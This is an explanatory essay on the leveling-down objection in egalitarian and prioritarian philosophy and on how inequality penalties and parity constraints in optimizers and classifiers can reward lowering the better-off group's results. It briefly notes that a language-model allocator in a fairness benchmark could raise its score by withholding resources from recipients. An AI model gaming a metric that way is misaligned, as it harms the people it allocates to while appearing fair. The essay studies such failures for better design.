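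Prioritarians can agree with egalitarians about many cases, including Parfit's Divided World, if f is concave enough. If f(w) is √w, a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 scores slightly better than one with everyone at 140. If f(w) is −1/w, which gives more priority to the worse-off, the world with everyone at 140 scores better.

But Temkin thinks the view leaves out what egalitarians care about. However far ahead the best-off already are, it counts any further gain to them as an improvement if nobody else is made worse off. It also can't explain why some people feel ashamed of being better off than others. On the priority view, such people can regret that others are badly off, but the only thing to regret about their own position is that it isn't even better. Prioritarians may accept all this, since they are offering a replacement for egalitarianism, not a version of it.

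### Whether the priority view escapes the objection

Several philosophers argue that the priority view also faces the leveling-down objection. Ingmar Persson, as Weber reports, points out that leveling down raises the average moral value of a unit of welfare, because it removes the units that matter least. If moral value is the square root of welfare, people at 64 and 16 have a total moral value of 12 spread over 80 units of welfare, or 0.15 per unit. If both are at 16, the figure is 8 over 32 units, or 0.25. Weber answers that prioritarians don't value this average, so raising it is no more a problem for their view than if leveling down happened to raise the proportion of people who like scrambled eggs, which it might.

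Temkin reports another argument from Persson. Many people turn to the priority view because they think outcomes can be better only by being better for people. This view also suggests that a bigger improvement must be a bigger benefit to people. Prioritarians deny this, because they think the same benefit improves the outcome more when it goes to someone worse off. Temkin concludes that prioritarians and telic egalitarians both accept values that go beyond what is good for people, so preferring the priority view on person-affecting grounds would be a mistake.

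This shows less than it seems to, because on the priority view a change can't be better unless someone benefits, which is all the Slogan requires. Prioritarians reject only the further idea that the size of the improvement must match the size of the benefit.

Brown examines the phrase "better in some respect," on which the objection depends. On his analysis, which Weber simplifies, one outcome is better than another in some respect if a difference in that respect alone would make it better all things considered. If two outcomes have the same total welfare and differ only in how equally people share it, prioritarians prefer the more equal one. By Brown's test, they must therefore say that leveling down makes things better with respect to equality. Weber replies that prioritarians place no final value on equality, so a leveled-down outcome isn't better in their own terms.

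Brown's view has some arithmetical support. If a prioritarian scores outcomes by adding square roots, two people at 64 and 16 score 12, the same as two people at 36. The average of 64 and 16 is 40, so the prioritarian can be described as subtracting 4 for inequality. If both people are at 16, the average is 16 and nothing is subtracted. Leveling down has therefore reduced the average by 24 and the amount subtracted for inequality by 4. A pluralist egalitarian would describe the change in exactly this way, so the score is consistent with both views.

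Subramanian, who draws on work by Broome and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, concludes that the usual contrast separates two types of egalitarian, not egalitarians from non-egalitarians. *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* argues that any measure that works for one view works for the other. Jensen (2003), in *What is the difference between (moderate) egalitarianism and prioritarianism?*, points out that egalitarians could define their view by how they value benefits to individuals rather than by ranking outcomes according to inequality.

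Broome (2015) shows in *Equality Versus Priority* that the views still differ in substance. The prioritarian formula adds up a separate term for each person, so nobody's term depends on how others fare. An egalitarian formula can't have this structure. Broome describes two alternatives that prioritarians must regard as equally good, while egalitarians must rank one above the other.

A coin toss can produce such a pair. In one lottery, heads puts Ann and Bob both at 16 and tails puts them both at 64. In another, heads puts Ann at 16 and Bob at 64, and tails does the reverse. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries. With the square root, the first lottery scores 8 or 16, for an average of 12, and the second always scores 12. A prioritarian who ranks lotteries by average score is indifferent between them, but an egalitarian prefers the first because it never leaves one person worse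 off than the other.

The inequality penalty is therefore a by-product of adding up individual terms, and it doesn't show that prioritarians secretly value equality. It disappears from their reasoning when, as in the coin toss, they could achieve equality without changing anyone's chances. Brown fairly asks for an account of "better in a respect", and prioritarians can answer that the respects that count are the terms in their sum.

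Broome also doubts whether the priority view is intelligible. The view needs a measure of how much a benefit is worth to a person that is separate from how much the benefit improves the outcome. Parfit replied that egalitarians need this distinction too, since they also think a smaller benefit to someone worse off can improve the outcome more. He believed the doubt could be answered, but he assumed this without argument.

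### One person's risk and many people's claims

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different problem in 2009. In their example, which Weber sets out, a healthy young adult will soon develop one of two equally likely conditions. One would leave her bedridden, and the other would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometers. She can take only one treatment and must take it before she knows which condition she will get. One treatment would improve the worse condition, so that she could leave her bed but would need help to sit up or move about. The other would cure the milder condition. She is indifferent between the treatments, and a well-meaning stranger has to choose for her.

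Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should be indifferent too. Now suppose that half of a group of young adults will get the worse condition and half the milder one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should then treat the worse condition, because otherwise some people would be left very badly off for the sake of others who are better off. Prioritarians favor treating the worse condition in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that prioritarians ignore the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between separate lives.

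O'Neill replied, in an argument Weber also reports, that the young woman's indifference shows only that the two treatments are equally valuable to her, not that they are equally valuable morally. Parfit sharpened the disagreement with an example in which Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. We can arrange either to raise him to 20 if he turns out to be at 10, or to raise him to 91 if he turns out to be at 80. The second arrangement has the larger expected benefit, 5.5 against 5, but Parfit would choose the first.

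He then added a second person, Ted, who will be at 80 if Tom is at 10 and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Otsuka agrees that in this case we should help whichever of them is badly off. But Tom's prospects and the possible effects on him are the same as when he was alone. Parfit argued that if Tom ended up at 10 and we hadn't helped him, his complaint would be the same in both cases. Otsuka can still point out that with Ted present, the help Tom missed went to someone better off, whereas when Tom was alone we took the gamble entirely for his sake. That difference seems morally relevant, though it may not be enough to make Parfit's choice unreasonable.

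Parfit's choice has a drawback that resembles leveling down. In both cases, it gives everyone involved a lower expected benefit. Parfit accepted this because the person who turns out to be badly off may actually gain.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, distinguishes Parfit's approach, which applies f to final outcomes, from one that applies f to each person's expected welfare. The second approach favors the larger expected benefit for Tom. In the case with Ted, it also favors expectations of 50.5 each over expectations of 50 each, even though one of the two men is then certain to be left at 10. As the paper's title indicates, this approach also conflicts with a version of the Pareto principle for sequences of choices. In *The Priority View*, David McCarthy defines prioritarianism in terms of risk and argues that it fails on both ethical and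 conceptual grounds.

Some philosophers respond by making fairness a matter of competing claims. Otsuka, Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey developed a view on which people have claims only to benefits that we could give them. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain, and the worse off they are than others whose interests conflict with theirs. Segev (2009), in *Second-order equality and levelling down*, also treats equality as part of fairness in resolving conflicts between people, and holds that this conception avoids the leveling-down objection. A claims view could avoid the objection because leveling down benefits nobody and so satisfies nobody's claim.

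In *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, Lange (2016) compares this with a view on which claims depend on a person's absolute level and priority applies only to conflicts between people. In his test case, a parent will have one of two pairs of twins, either Anne and her sister or Chloe and her sister, with equal probability. Anne and Chloe would each be at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is full health, and treatment would raise either of them to 0.7. Anne's sister would be at 0.2 and Chloe's at 1, and neither sister can be helped. The treatments for Anne and Chloe are in different regions, and the parent has to choose where to move before knowing which twins will be born.

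Lange thinks the parent should choose the move that would help Chloe, because she would be worse off than her sister. A prioritarian sees no difference between Anne and Chloe. The original competing claims view doesn't either, because the sisters have nothing at stake. Lange therefore modifies that view.

His modification brings back a version of the old question. If Chloe's claim is stronger because her sister is healthy, making the sister ill would weaken the claim without helping Chloe. People who use a claims view only to decide how to distribute benefits can treat this as pointless, but if they also use it to rank outcomes by how many strong claims go unmet, they would have to count the sister's illness as an improvement in one respect.

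Stefánsson, drawing on work with Jake Nebel, describes a further problem for prioritarians and some egalitarians. Suppose for simplicity that welfare is proportional to income. Two people could each earn £20,000 a year, or one could earn £20,200 and the other £19,820. The total is only £20 higher in the unequal option, so many people with egalitarian sympathies would prefer equal incomes. On a standard version of the priority view, anyone with this preference must also accept the much stranger conclusion that we should reject some investments that would reduce one generation's welfare by less than 10% and give an equally large later generation an unlimited gain.

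The reason is that f has to bend very sharply for such a small inequality to outweigh £20. It then soon gives almost no weight to further gains, so even unlimited gains add up to little. Prioritarians can avoid this result by caring less about small inequalities, which moves them closer to utilitarianism. Egalitarians who weight people's welfare by their rank, from worst-off to best-off, face a similar dilemma, although their view never favors leveling down on balance.

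## When an inequality penalty rewards making someone worse off

Pluralists who see some good in leveling down usually add that the lost welfare outweighs that good. In an objective with an inequality penalty, the result of this comparison depends on the penalty weight λ. The objective rewards leveling down if its score rises when the best-off party loses one unit and nothing else changes.

### Subtracting the gap

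Let H be the number of cancers the hospital's program finds in the higher group and L the number it finds in the lower group. A simple objective is the total minus λ times the gap:

score = H + L − λ(H − L)

If H falls by one, the total falls by 1 and the penalty falls by λ, so the score changes by λ − 1. It rises whenever λ is greater than 1. Rearranging the formula shows why:

score = (1 − λ)H + (1 + λ)L

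When λ is below 1, each extra cancer found in the higher group raises the score, but by less than one found in the lower group. When λ is above 1, each extra cancer found in the higher group lowers the score.

| Option | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90, 70) | 160 − 20λ | 150 | 120 | 40 |
| B (90, 80) | 170 − 10λ | 165 | 150 | 110 |
| C (82, 78) | 160 − 4λ | 158 | 152 | 136 |
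| D (70, 70) | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| E (65, 65) | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

If A and D were the only options, the optimizer would switch from A to D at λ = 1. Above λ = 1.5, even E beats A, although E finds fewer cancers in both groups.

With all five options available, the optimizer picks B when λ is below about 1.67, C when λ is between there and 5, and D when λ is above 5. It never picks E, because D has the same gap and a larger total. At λ = 1.2, the objective already ranks D above A, but this does no harm because B is available and the optimizer picks it. At λ = 2, the optimizer picks C, which finds eight fewer cancers than B in the higher group and two fewer in the lower group.

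Adding options to the menu can make the outcome better or worse. Suppose the engineers can start from B and raise the higher group's threshold by any amount. They can then reach 80 and 80, which scores 160 at every weight. This option beats B once λ passes 1, so leveling down starts at a lower weight than before. But it also beats C and D at every positive weight, so neither group ever falls below 80, whereas a large enough weight on the original menu leaves both groups at 70.

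The threshold of 1 applies only to this way of writing the objective. If the objective uses the average of the two groups instead of the total, one unit lost by the higher group lowers the average by only half a point, so leveling down improves the objective once λ passes 0.5. With n groups, if the objective uses the average and penalizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, the threshold is 1/n, or 0.1 for ten groups.

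Developers often choose the weight by trying many values. In their employment experiments, Tanji and colleagues tried weights from about 3 to one million. They used a different fairness measure, so the thresholds above don't apply. But a search that wide can easily cross a threshold nobody has calculated.

### Limiting the gap

If the hospital instead constrains the gap to at most 5, C, D and E qualify, and the optimizer picks C because it has the largest total. If the hospital allows no gap, the optimizer still picks D. A constraint acts like an unlimited weight on any gap beyond the limit, because no number of extra cancers found can make up for exceeding it.

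Loosening the tolerance from 0 to 4 lets the optimizer replace D with C, which finds 20 more cancers for 4 more points of gap, or 5 cancers per point. Loosening it from 4 to 10 lets it replace C with B, which finds another 10 cancers for 6 more points of gap, or about 1.67 per point. The penalty version switches between the same options at these weights.

Managers who insist on a gap of zero therefore miss five more cancers for each of the last four points of gap they close. To set a penalty, someone has to write down in advance how many missed cancers are acceptable per point, whereas under a constraint that number depends on what the engineers can build, and nobody has to look at it.

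### Penalizing the variance

Another common penalty uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

score = mean − λ · variance

With n parties, a small loss to one of them lowers the mean by 1/n per unit lost. If that party is d units above the mean, the loss also lowers the variance by 2d/n per unit. The loss therefore raises the score when 2λd > 1, that is, when the party is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

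Suppose the lower group stays at 70, the engineers can change only the higher group's result, and λ is 0.1. Leveling down then raises the score as long as the higher group is more than 5 above the mean. The optimizer lowers the higher group from 90 to 80, where the mean is 75, and the score rises from 70 to 72.5. Continuing down to 70 would bring the score back to 70. The optimizer stops partway because the variance penalty falls by less with each further reduction in the gap. If the penalty were proportional to the gap itself, each unit of gap would reduce the score by the same amount, so the optimizer would either level down completely or not at all.

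If the optimizer can choose from the full menu at λ = 0.1, it picks B, whose higher group is exactly 5 above the mean. It switches to C when λ passes about 0.24 and to D when λ passes 2.5.

Investors have used this formula since the 1950s, with an investment's possible outcomes in place of the parties and variance as a measure of risk. In that setting, *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same limit of 1/(2λ), in different notation. It repeats an example from earlier work in which one investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second never pays less and sometimes pays more, but with λ = 1 it scores about 0.56, compared with 1.25 for the first.

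If the four payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are instead the welfare of four people, an optimizer that can only take welfare away will cut the two best-off people to 2.5. This lowers the mean to 2 and leaves those two people exactly half a unit above it. The score rises from 1.25 to 1.625, even though two people are worse off and nobody is better off.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) acknowledges that mean-variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less". It uses a corrected score that sets aside part of the payoff so that the rest scores as high as possible. The investor still keeps the money set aside. The corrected score ignores a gain at the top instead of punishing it. Wang and colleagues object that it can't distinguish the two investments in the example, since it trims both to 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5.

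*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also uses a variance penalty, applying it to the wealth of all the players when training an AI system that offers contracts to other agents. As the penalty's weight λ grows without limit, the chosen contract should approach the one with the least variance. That result assumes the agents' actions are fixed. In training, the agents respond to the contract, so a contract that equalizes wealth can also change the total wealth.

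### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

Minimizing the Gini coefficient alone, like minimizing the gap alone, can reward making someone worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome that costs two agents 1 and 2 with an outcome that costs them 3 each. The Gini coefficient is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so minimizing it selects the outcome that is worse for both. Three other standard indices (Jain, Hoover and the coefficient of variation) rank the two outcomes the same way. The paper concludes that such indices may be useful for evaluating inequality but are dangerous to optimize.

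The same caution applies to *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model distributes resources among smaller models in 63 cases. After each round, the allocator receives an efficiency score based on return on investment and a fairness score based on the Gini coefficient. An allocator that optimized only for fairness could improve its score by withholding resources from the recipients that had received the most.

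Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient avoids this. For two parties, the result is ¾L + ¼H, so the better-off party counts for a third as much as the worse-off party. For N people, the richest has a weight of 1/N² and the poorest a weight of (2N − 1)/N². Every weight is positive, so pure leveling down never raises the score. But in a population of 1,000, the richest person's weight is one millionth, a thousandth of its value in an ordinary average, so a large loss to that person would barely change the score.

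Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, finds exactly how far the penalty can go. The "No Leveling Down Theorem" concerns the objective

score = total × (1 − λ · Gini)

and proves that a gain to one person never lowers the score if, and only if, λ is at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of people. This is 2 for two people and falls towards 1 as the population grows.

The theorem is closely related to Gustafsson's argument about the sum of all pairwise differences, where the highest safe weight was 1/(n − 1). The total multiplied by the Gini coefficient equals that sum divided by n, so Wei's limit is Gustafsson's multiplied by n. The Gini version can keep a weight near 1 in a population of any size because its measure already divides by n.

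If the engineers subtract λ times the Gini coefficient from the mean instead of multiplying, leveling down can raise the score again, and the one-unit test no longer finds every case. At λ = 170, option A scores about 69.38. Lowering the higher group from 90 to 89 reduces the score slightly, to 69.34, but lowering it all the way to 70, as in option D, raises the score to 70. An optimizer that makes only small improvements would stay at A, while one that compares distant options would find D. The weight is this large only because the results are out of 100. If the engineers record them as 0.90 and 0.70, the same thing happens at λ = 1.7.

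### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated planner to set income taxes for simulated workers, who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. In some runs the planner's objective was equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is

1 − N/(N − 1) · Gini

The extra factor makes equality range from 0 to 1 in small populations, where the ordinary Gini coefficient can't reach 1. With four workers, for example, the coefficient's maximum is 0.75.

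This objective is Wei's formula with λ set at the limit, so the richest worker's weight is zero. With two workers, the score is twice the smaller income. With four, it is 2 times the lowest income, plus 4/3 times the second lowest, plus 2/3 times the third lowest. Pure leveling down never raises the score, but destroying the richest worker's coins until that worker is level with the second richest leaves it unchanged.

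In the simulation, the planner can't destroy coins, because all tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. If nobody's behavior or rank changes, taking one coin from the richest of four workers and sharing it out raises the score by exactly 1. The score therefore strongly rewards redistribution but doesn't directly reward waste.

Workers do change their behavior, however. If the richest worker responds to a tax by building fewer houses, the lost income lowers the planner's objective only if others lose as a result, through smaller tax payments or less trade. Zheng and colleagues saw the effect on trade when the tax rate in the second-highest bracket rose. The most skilled builder bought fewer materials, prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though the bracket didn't apply to them.

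Compared with taxes from a standard economic formula, the learned taxes raised equality times productivity by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. Since the richest worker has no weight in this score, it can rise only if at least one of the lower incomes rises. So pure leveling down can't explain the improvement, though the richest may still have lost more than was necessary.

An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported equality 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than with no taxes. Together these changes raise the product of equality and productivity by about 31%, so the objective rises despite the lost output. The two percentages don't show who bore the loss.

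### People and agents who dislike being behind

Economists also use inequality penalties to describe how individuals behave. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose that in a two-person game, a person with income x facing someone with income y has the utility

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much the person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1.

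Fehr and Schmidt exclude values of β of 1 and above because a person with β = 1 would be prepared to throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead, which they find very implausible. The same threshold applies to λ when the objective is the total minus λ times the gap. An engineer who sets λ above 1 has built an optimizer that will waste resources to narrow the gap, behavior that Fehr and Schmidt thought too strange to attribute to people.

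They see no reason to limit α. Suppose a person who is behind can destroy one dollar of the other's income at a cost of c dollars. The person loses c and the gap shrinks by 1 − c, so the person's utility changes by −c + α(1 − c). Destroying the dollar raises the person's utility whenever c is less than α/(1 + α). For α = 4 the limit is 0.80, so the person would give up almost $1 to destroy $1.25 of the other's income.

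If the two people have $70 and $90 and destroying a dollar costs 50 cents, the person with $70 will, at α = 4, spend $20 to destroy $40 of the other's money. Both end up with $50, and the spender's utility rises from −10 to 50.

Something similar happens in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. According to the formula, the second player rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is about 44% when α is 4. In experiments, people often reject low offers, and most proposers offer between 40% and 50%. The rejections are good evidence that some people will give up money to make others worse off, but they don't show that inequality is the only reason. People may want to punish an unfair proposer, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter.

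*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested such penalties in learning agents. Ten agents collected apples in a shared field and could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5, so the groups' earnings would be unequal even if all the agents behaved identically.

One version of the training penalized each agent when its reward differed from the average of the others. Both types of agent fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues concluded that the low earners were targeting the high earners, since removing one narrows the gap. The evidence is indirect, because high earners may also have been hitting each other, and removing any rival leaves more apples for the shooter. But the difference in time out of the game disappeared under a modified method that,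 among other changes, compared each agent's reward with its own possible range.

Another version used a penalty like Fehr and Schmidt's. The low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

### Monotone objectives

All these cases follow from monotonicity. An objective is monotone if its score always rises when one party gains and nobody loses. If two options differ only in that someone is worse off in the second, a monotone objective must give the first a higher score, because moving from the second to the first benefits someone and harms nobody. It therefore never rewards pure leveling down, whatever other options are available. For the same reason, it never selects a Pareto-dominated option, so it also rules out C when B is available.

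The converse holds too. If an objective is not monotone, there are two outcomes where one is better for someone and worse for nobody, yet doesn't score higher. An optimizer choosing between only those two could pick the worse one.

| Objective | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 70 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 75 | 82.5 | 79 | 70 | 65 |
| Equality × productivity | 140 | 160 | 156 | 140 | 130 |

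B scores highest in every row, but only mean × (1 − Gini) is monotone, so a good result on one menu doesn't show that an objective is safe. A and D tie under the variance penalty because lowering the higher group to 80 raises the score and lowering it further brings the score back down. They tie under equality times productivity because the higher group's result doesn't affect the score.

Hall and colleagues require something slightly weaker than monotonicity. Under their Pareto principle, an outcome must rank higher if it is strictly better for everyone. This decides between A and E but not between A and D, where the lower group's result is the same. They also require continuity, which means that tiny changes can't abruptly reverse a ranking. If D were slightly worse for both groups, A would have to rank above it. Because this holds however small the difference is, continuity implies that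 A must rank at least as high as D itself. Together, the two requirements allow a tie, as in the AI Economist, but never a preference for leveling down.

Monotone objectives can still favor equality. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a family of monotone objectives that give every party a positive weight and the worse-off larger weights.

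### What weight a pluralist needs

A pluralist who values both welfare and equality can have an objective that rises when someone is made worse off. If the total measures welfare and the gap measures inequality, Parfit's moderate egalitarians are pluralists who give the gap a weight λ below 1, and his strong egalitarians give it a weight above 1. The claim that the welfare lost by leveling down always outweighs the equality gained therefore requires assuming not just pluralism but also a λ below 1.

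Wei gives two judgments that many egalitarians would share. The first is that a world where half the people are at 10 and half at 9 is better than one where everyone is at 1, a level that stands for decades of torture. The second is that a world where everyone is at 3 is better than one where half are at 2 and half at 6. If each half is treated as one party, the first judgment requires λ to be below 17, and the second requires it to be above 0.5. Someone who accepts both could set λ at 0.8 and never favor leveling down on balance, or set it at 8 and favor it often.

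A person's judgments about individual cases may not fit any weight. Wei describes a person who prefers 6 and 6 to 5 and 9 because it is equal, prefers 6 and 7 to 6 and 6 because someone gains and nobody loses, and prefers 5 and 9 to 6 and 7 because neither is equal and 5 and 9 has the larger total. These preferences form a cycle, so no score can match them all. If the score is the total minus λ times the gap, the first preference requires λ to be above 1/2, the second below 1, and the third below 1/3, but no λ is both above 1/2 and below 1/3.

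Of the three preferences, only the one for 6 and 7 over 6 and 6 concerns pure leveling down, and it is the one that requires λ to be below 1. Pluralists who want to rule out leveling down on balance have to defend that limit directly, because judgments about extreme cases like the torture example are compatible with weights far above 1.

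## How parity constraints lower a classifier's results for the better-off group

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants to approve or reject. A parity target requires equal rates across groups but doesn't set their level, so a lender can meet demographic parity by approving everyone, nobody or 37% of each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the target. This tends to lower the better-off group's rate as well as raise the other group's.

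Suppose the lender's classifier estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone above 0.5. Approving an applicant whose chance is p is correct with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p. Reversing the classifier's decision therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.8 for an applicant at 0.9 but only 0.04 for one at 0.52. An optimizer that has to change some decisions starts with the applicants nearest the threshold, because reversing those decisions reduces accuracy the least.

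Both groups have applicants near the threshold, so the optimizer changes decisions in both. Suppose it reached demographic parity between two equally large groups only by approving more people in the worse-off group. The last applicant it approved might have a chance of 0.3, and that approval would reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4. The better-off group would still contain approved applicants barely above 0.5. Rejecting one of them would sacrifice almost no accuracy and make one of the extra approvals in the other group unnecessary, for a net gain of nearly 0.4 correct decisions. Such swaps keep improving accuracy until the two groups' thresholds are equally far from 0.5, one above and one below. So leveling up alone is never the most accurate way to reach demographic parity, as long as the better-off group has applicants close to the threshold.

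Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions about detaining defendants before trial. They scored each rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents minus a fixed amount for each person detained. They proved that the best rule without a parity target detains everyone above a single level of risk, while the best rule with a target of equal detention rates or equal false positive rates has a different threshold for each group.

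Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the proof to many more fairness measures and to targets that only narrow a gap. Their result holds however developers build the classifier, provided it can treat the groups differently. It may do so even when group membership is hidden from it. They examined a training method that was never given the protected attribute, using the Adult data, US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. As the method reduced the gap in positive predictions, it in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, presumably because other features are correlated with group membership.

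### A worked example

Two groups, M and F, each have 50 loan applicants, divided into five sets of ten. All applicants in a set have the same chance of repaying. Each cost in the table is for reversing all ten decisions in a set.

| Chance in M | Decision | Cost of reversing | Chance in F | Decision | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | approve | 8.0 | 0.9 | approve | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | approve | 6.0 | 0.6 | approve | 2.0 |
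| 0.7 | approve | 4.0 | 0.45 | reject | 1.0 |
| 0.52 | approve | 0.4 | 0.2 | reject | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | reject | 4.0 | 0.1 | reject | 8.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 approves 80% of M and 40% of F, and the lender can expect 73.7 of its 100 decisions to be correct. It could reach demographic parity at several levels:

| Approval rate in both groups | Change in M | Change in F | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
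| 40% | rejects the sets at 0.7 and 0.52 | none | 4.4 |
| 60% | rejects the set at 0.52 | approves the set at 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 80% | none | approves the sets at 0.45 and 0.2 | 7.0 |

Approving 40% of both groups would only level M down, and approving 80% of both would only level F up. The optimizer selects 60%, which gives the lowest loss. Ten more people in F get loans, and ten fewer in M do.

Whether M's loss was necessary depends on how many loans the lender can make. The original classifier and the parity classifier each approve 60 people. If the lender has money for only 60 loans, the ten extra loans in F have to come from M. If there is no cap, the lender can approve the ten extra people in F without rejecting anyone else in M. F's approval rate is 60% either way, so rejecting ten more people in M helps nobody in F. It also reduces accuracy, because making both changes loses 1.4 correct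 decisions, while approving the ten in F without rejecting more people in M loses 1.0. The optimizer rejects the ten people in M only because the gap in approval rates would otherwise be 20 points.

Equal opportunity does worse in this example. It requires equal recall, which is, of the people who would repay, the share the lender approves. The original classifier's recall is about 91% in M and 67% in F. The most accurate way to equalize recall is to reject the ten people in M at 0.52 and approve about four of the ten in F at 0.45. Recall is then 75% in both groups, and the lender makes 0.8 fewer correct decisions than with the original classifier. If the lender had instead approved all ten people in F and changed nothing in M, it would have made 1.0 fewer correct decisions, and recall would have been 91% in M and 87% in F. Both groups would have done much better, with a gap of 4 points and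 only 0.2 fewer correct decisions than under parity. The parity result is Pareto-dominated, as option C on the hospital's menu is by option B.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested their rules on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with the share detained fixed at 30%. The rule with a single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. When the rates were equalized, 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. An equal number of high-risk defendants were released instead, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%. Because the share detained was fixed, some defendants gained what others lost, so this was not pure leveling down, but the added crime would also harm the public.

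Detention is bad for the person detained, so the better-off group is the one detained less often. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of men and women in a system that predicts reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, requiring equal detention rates could keep women in prison longer.

### Tests with two fairness toolkits

To test whether standard software behaves this way, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two widely used packages for measuring and reducing gaps between groups. For Fairlearn, they used the code in its quick-start guide, which trains decision trees on the Adult data. A decision tree classifies each person through a series of yes-or-no questions. They changed the code to run three times, once for each rate the toolkit could equalize between men and women: positive predictions, true positives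 and true negatives. They also raised the limit from four questions in a row to ten, so that the trees could distinguish the groups well enough to treat them differently.

In all three runs, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's rate fell. The men's rate fell when the target was equal positive predictions or equal true positive rates, and the women's fell when the target was equal true negative rates. The original classifier had been better at recognizing women who earned less than $50,000 than men who did.

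These results fit the threshold mechanism, but a lower rate isn't always a loss for the people affected. A lower true negative rate for women means the program wrongly labels more of them as high earners. That mistake might help some of those women if a lender used the label to approve loans, but it would burden them if a tax inspector used it to choose whom to audit. The Adult data don't include any decision that depends on the prediction, so the test can't show whether the lower rate harmed anyone.

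AI Fairness 360 is a collection of research code by many different authors, and some of its samples failed to reduce unfairness even on their own training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues reported results for one that succeeded. It gives some training records more weight than others before the classifier learns from them. (They describe the data as German credit records in the text but as the Adult data in the caption to the results.) Here too, the women's results improved and the men's got worse.

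A report that gave only the gap, as is common, would show neither change. In the loan example, a developer could report that the gap had fallen from 40 points to zero and accuracy from 73.7% to 72.3%, and a reader could not tell that ten people in M had lost their loans. Parity at 40% and parity at 80% would also get a perfect score for fairness, although nobody in F gains from the first and nobody in M loses from the second. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would show the difference without new measurements, since the developer already needs both rates to calculate the gap.

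Even each group's separate rate doesn't show whether a loss was necessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues showed that men's loss on the Adult data was unnecessary. They used minimum rate constraints to give women the same rate of positive predictions as under ordinary demographic parity, without reducing men's rate.

Some parity methods don't move the groups towards each other. If a model can't tell the groups apart, even indirectly, it can't treat them differently. Developers can also choose a model badly, as with the image classifiers that became fairer by getting worse for every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider these cases more worrying than ordinary leveling down because the worse-off group may gain nothing.

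### When both groups lose

So far, the worse-off group has gained from parity because each extra approval was good for the person approved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a case where this isn't so. A hospital has a new drug for patients with a year to live. The drug makes that year much better for patients who tolerate it and much worse for those who suffer side effects. Measured in years of full health, a treated patient without side effects loses 0, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8.

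If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected loss of 0.8 × (1 − p). This is smaller than 0.4 only when p is above 0.5, which is the hospital's threshold for giving the drug. Minority patients are more likely to suffer side effects, so the hospital treats fewer of them. To equalize the treatment rates, it would treat some minority patients below 0.5, who can expect more harm than good from the drug, and stop treating some majority patients above 0.5, who can expect to benefit.

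The loan figures can also be read as patients' chances of avoiding a drug's side effects. Under parity at 60%, the ten patients in M at 0.52 go without the drug and lose an average of 0.016 healthy years each. The ten patients in F at 0.45 receive it and lose an average of 0.04 each. Together, the twenty patients lose 0.56 healthy years, and nobody gains.

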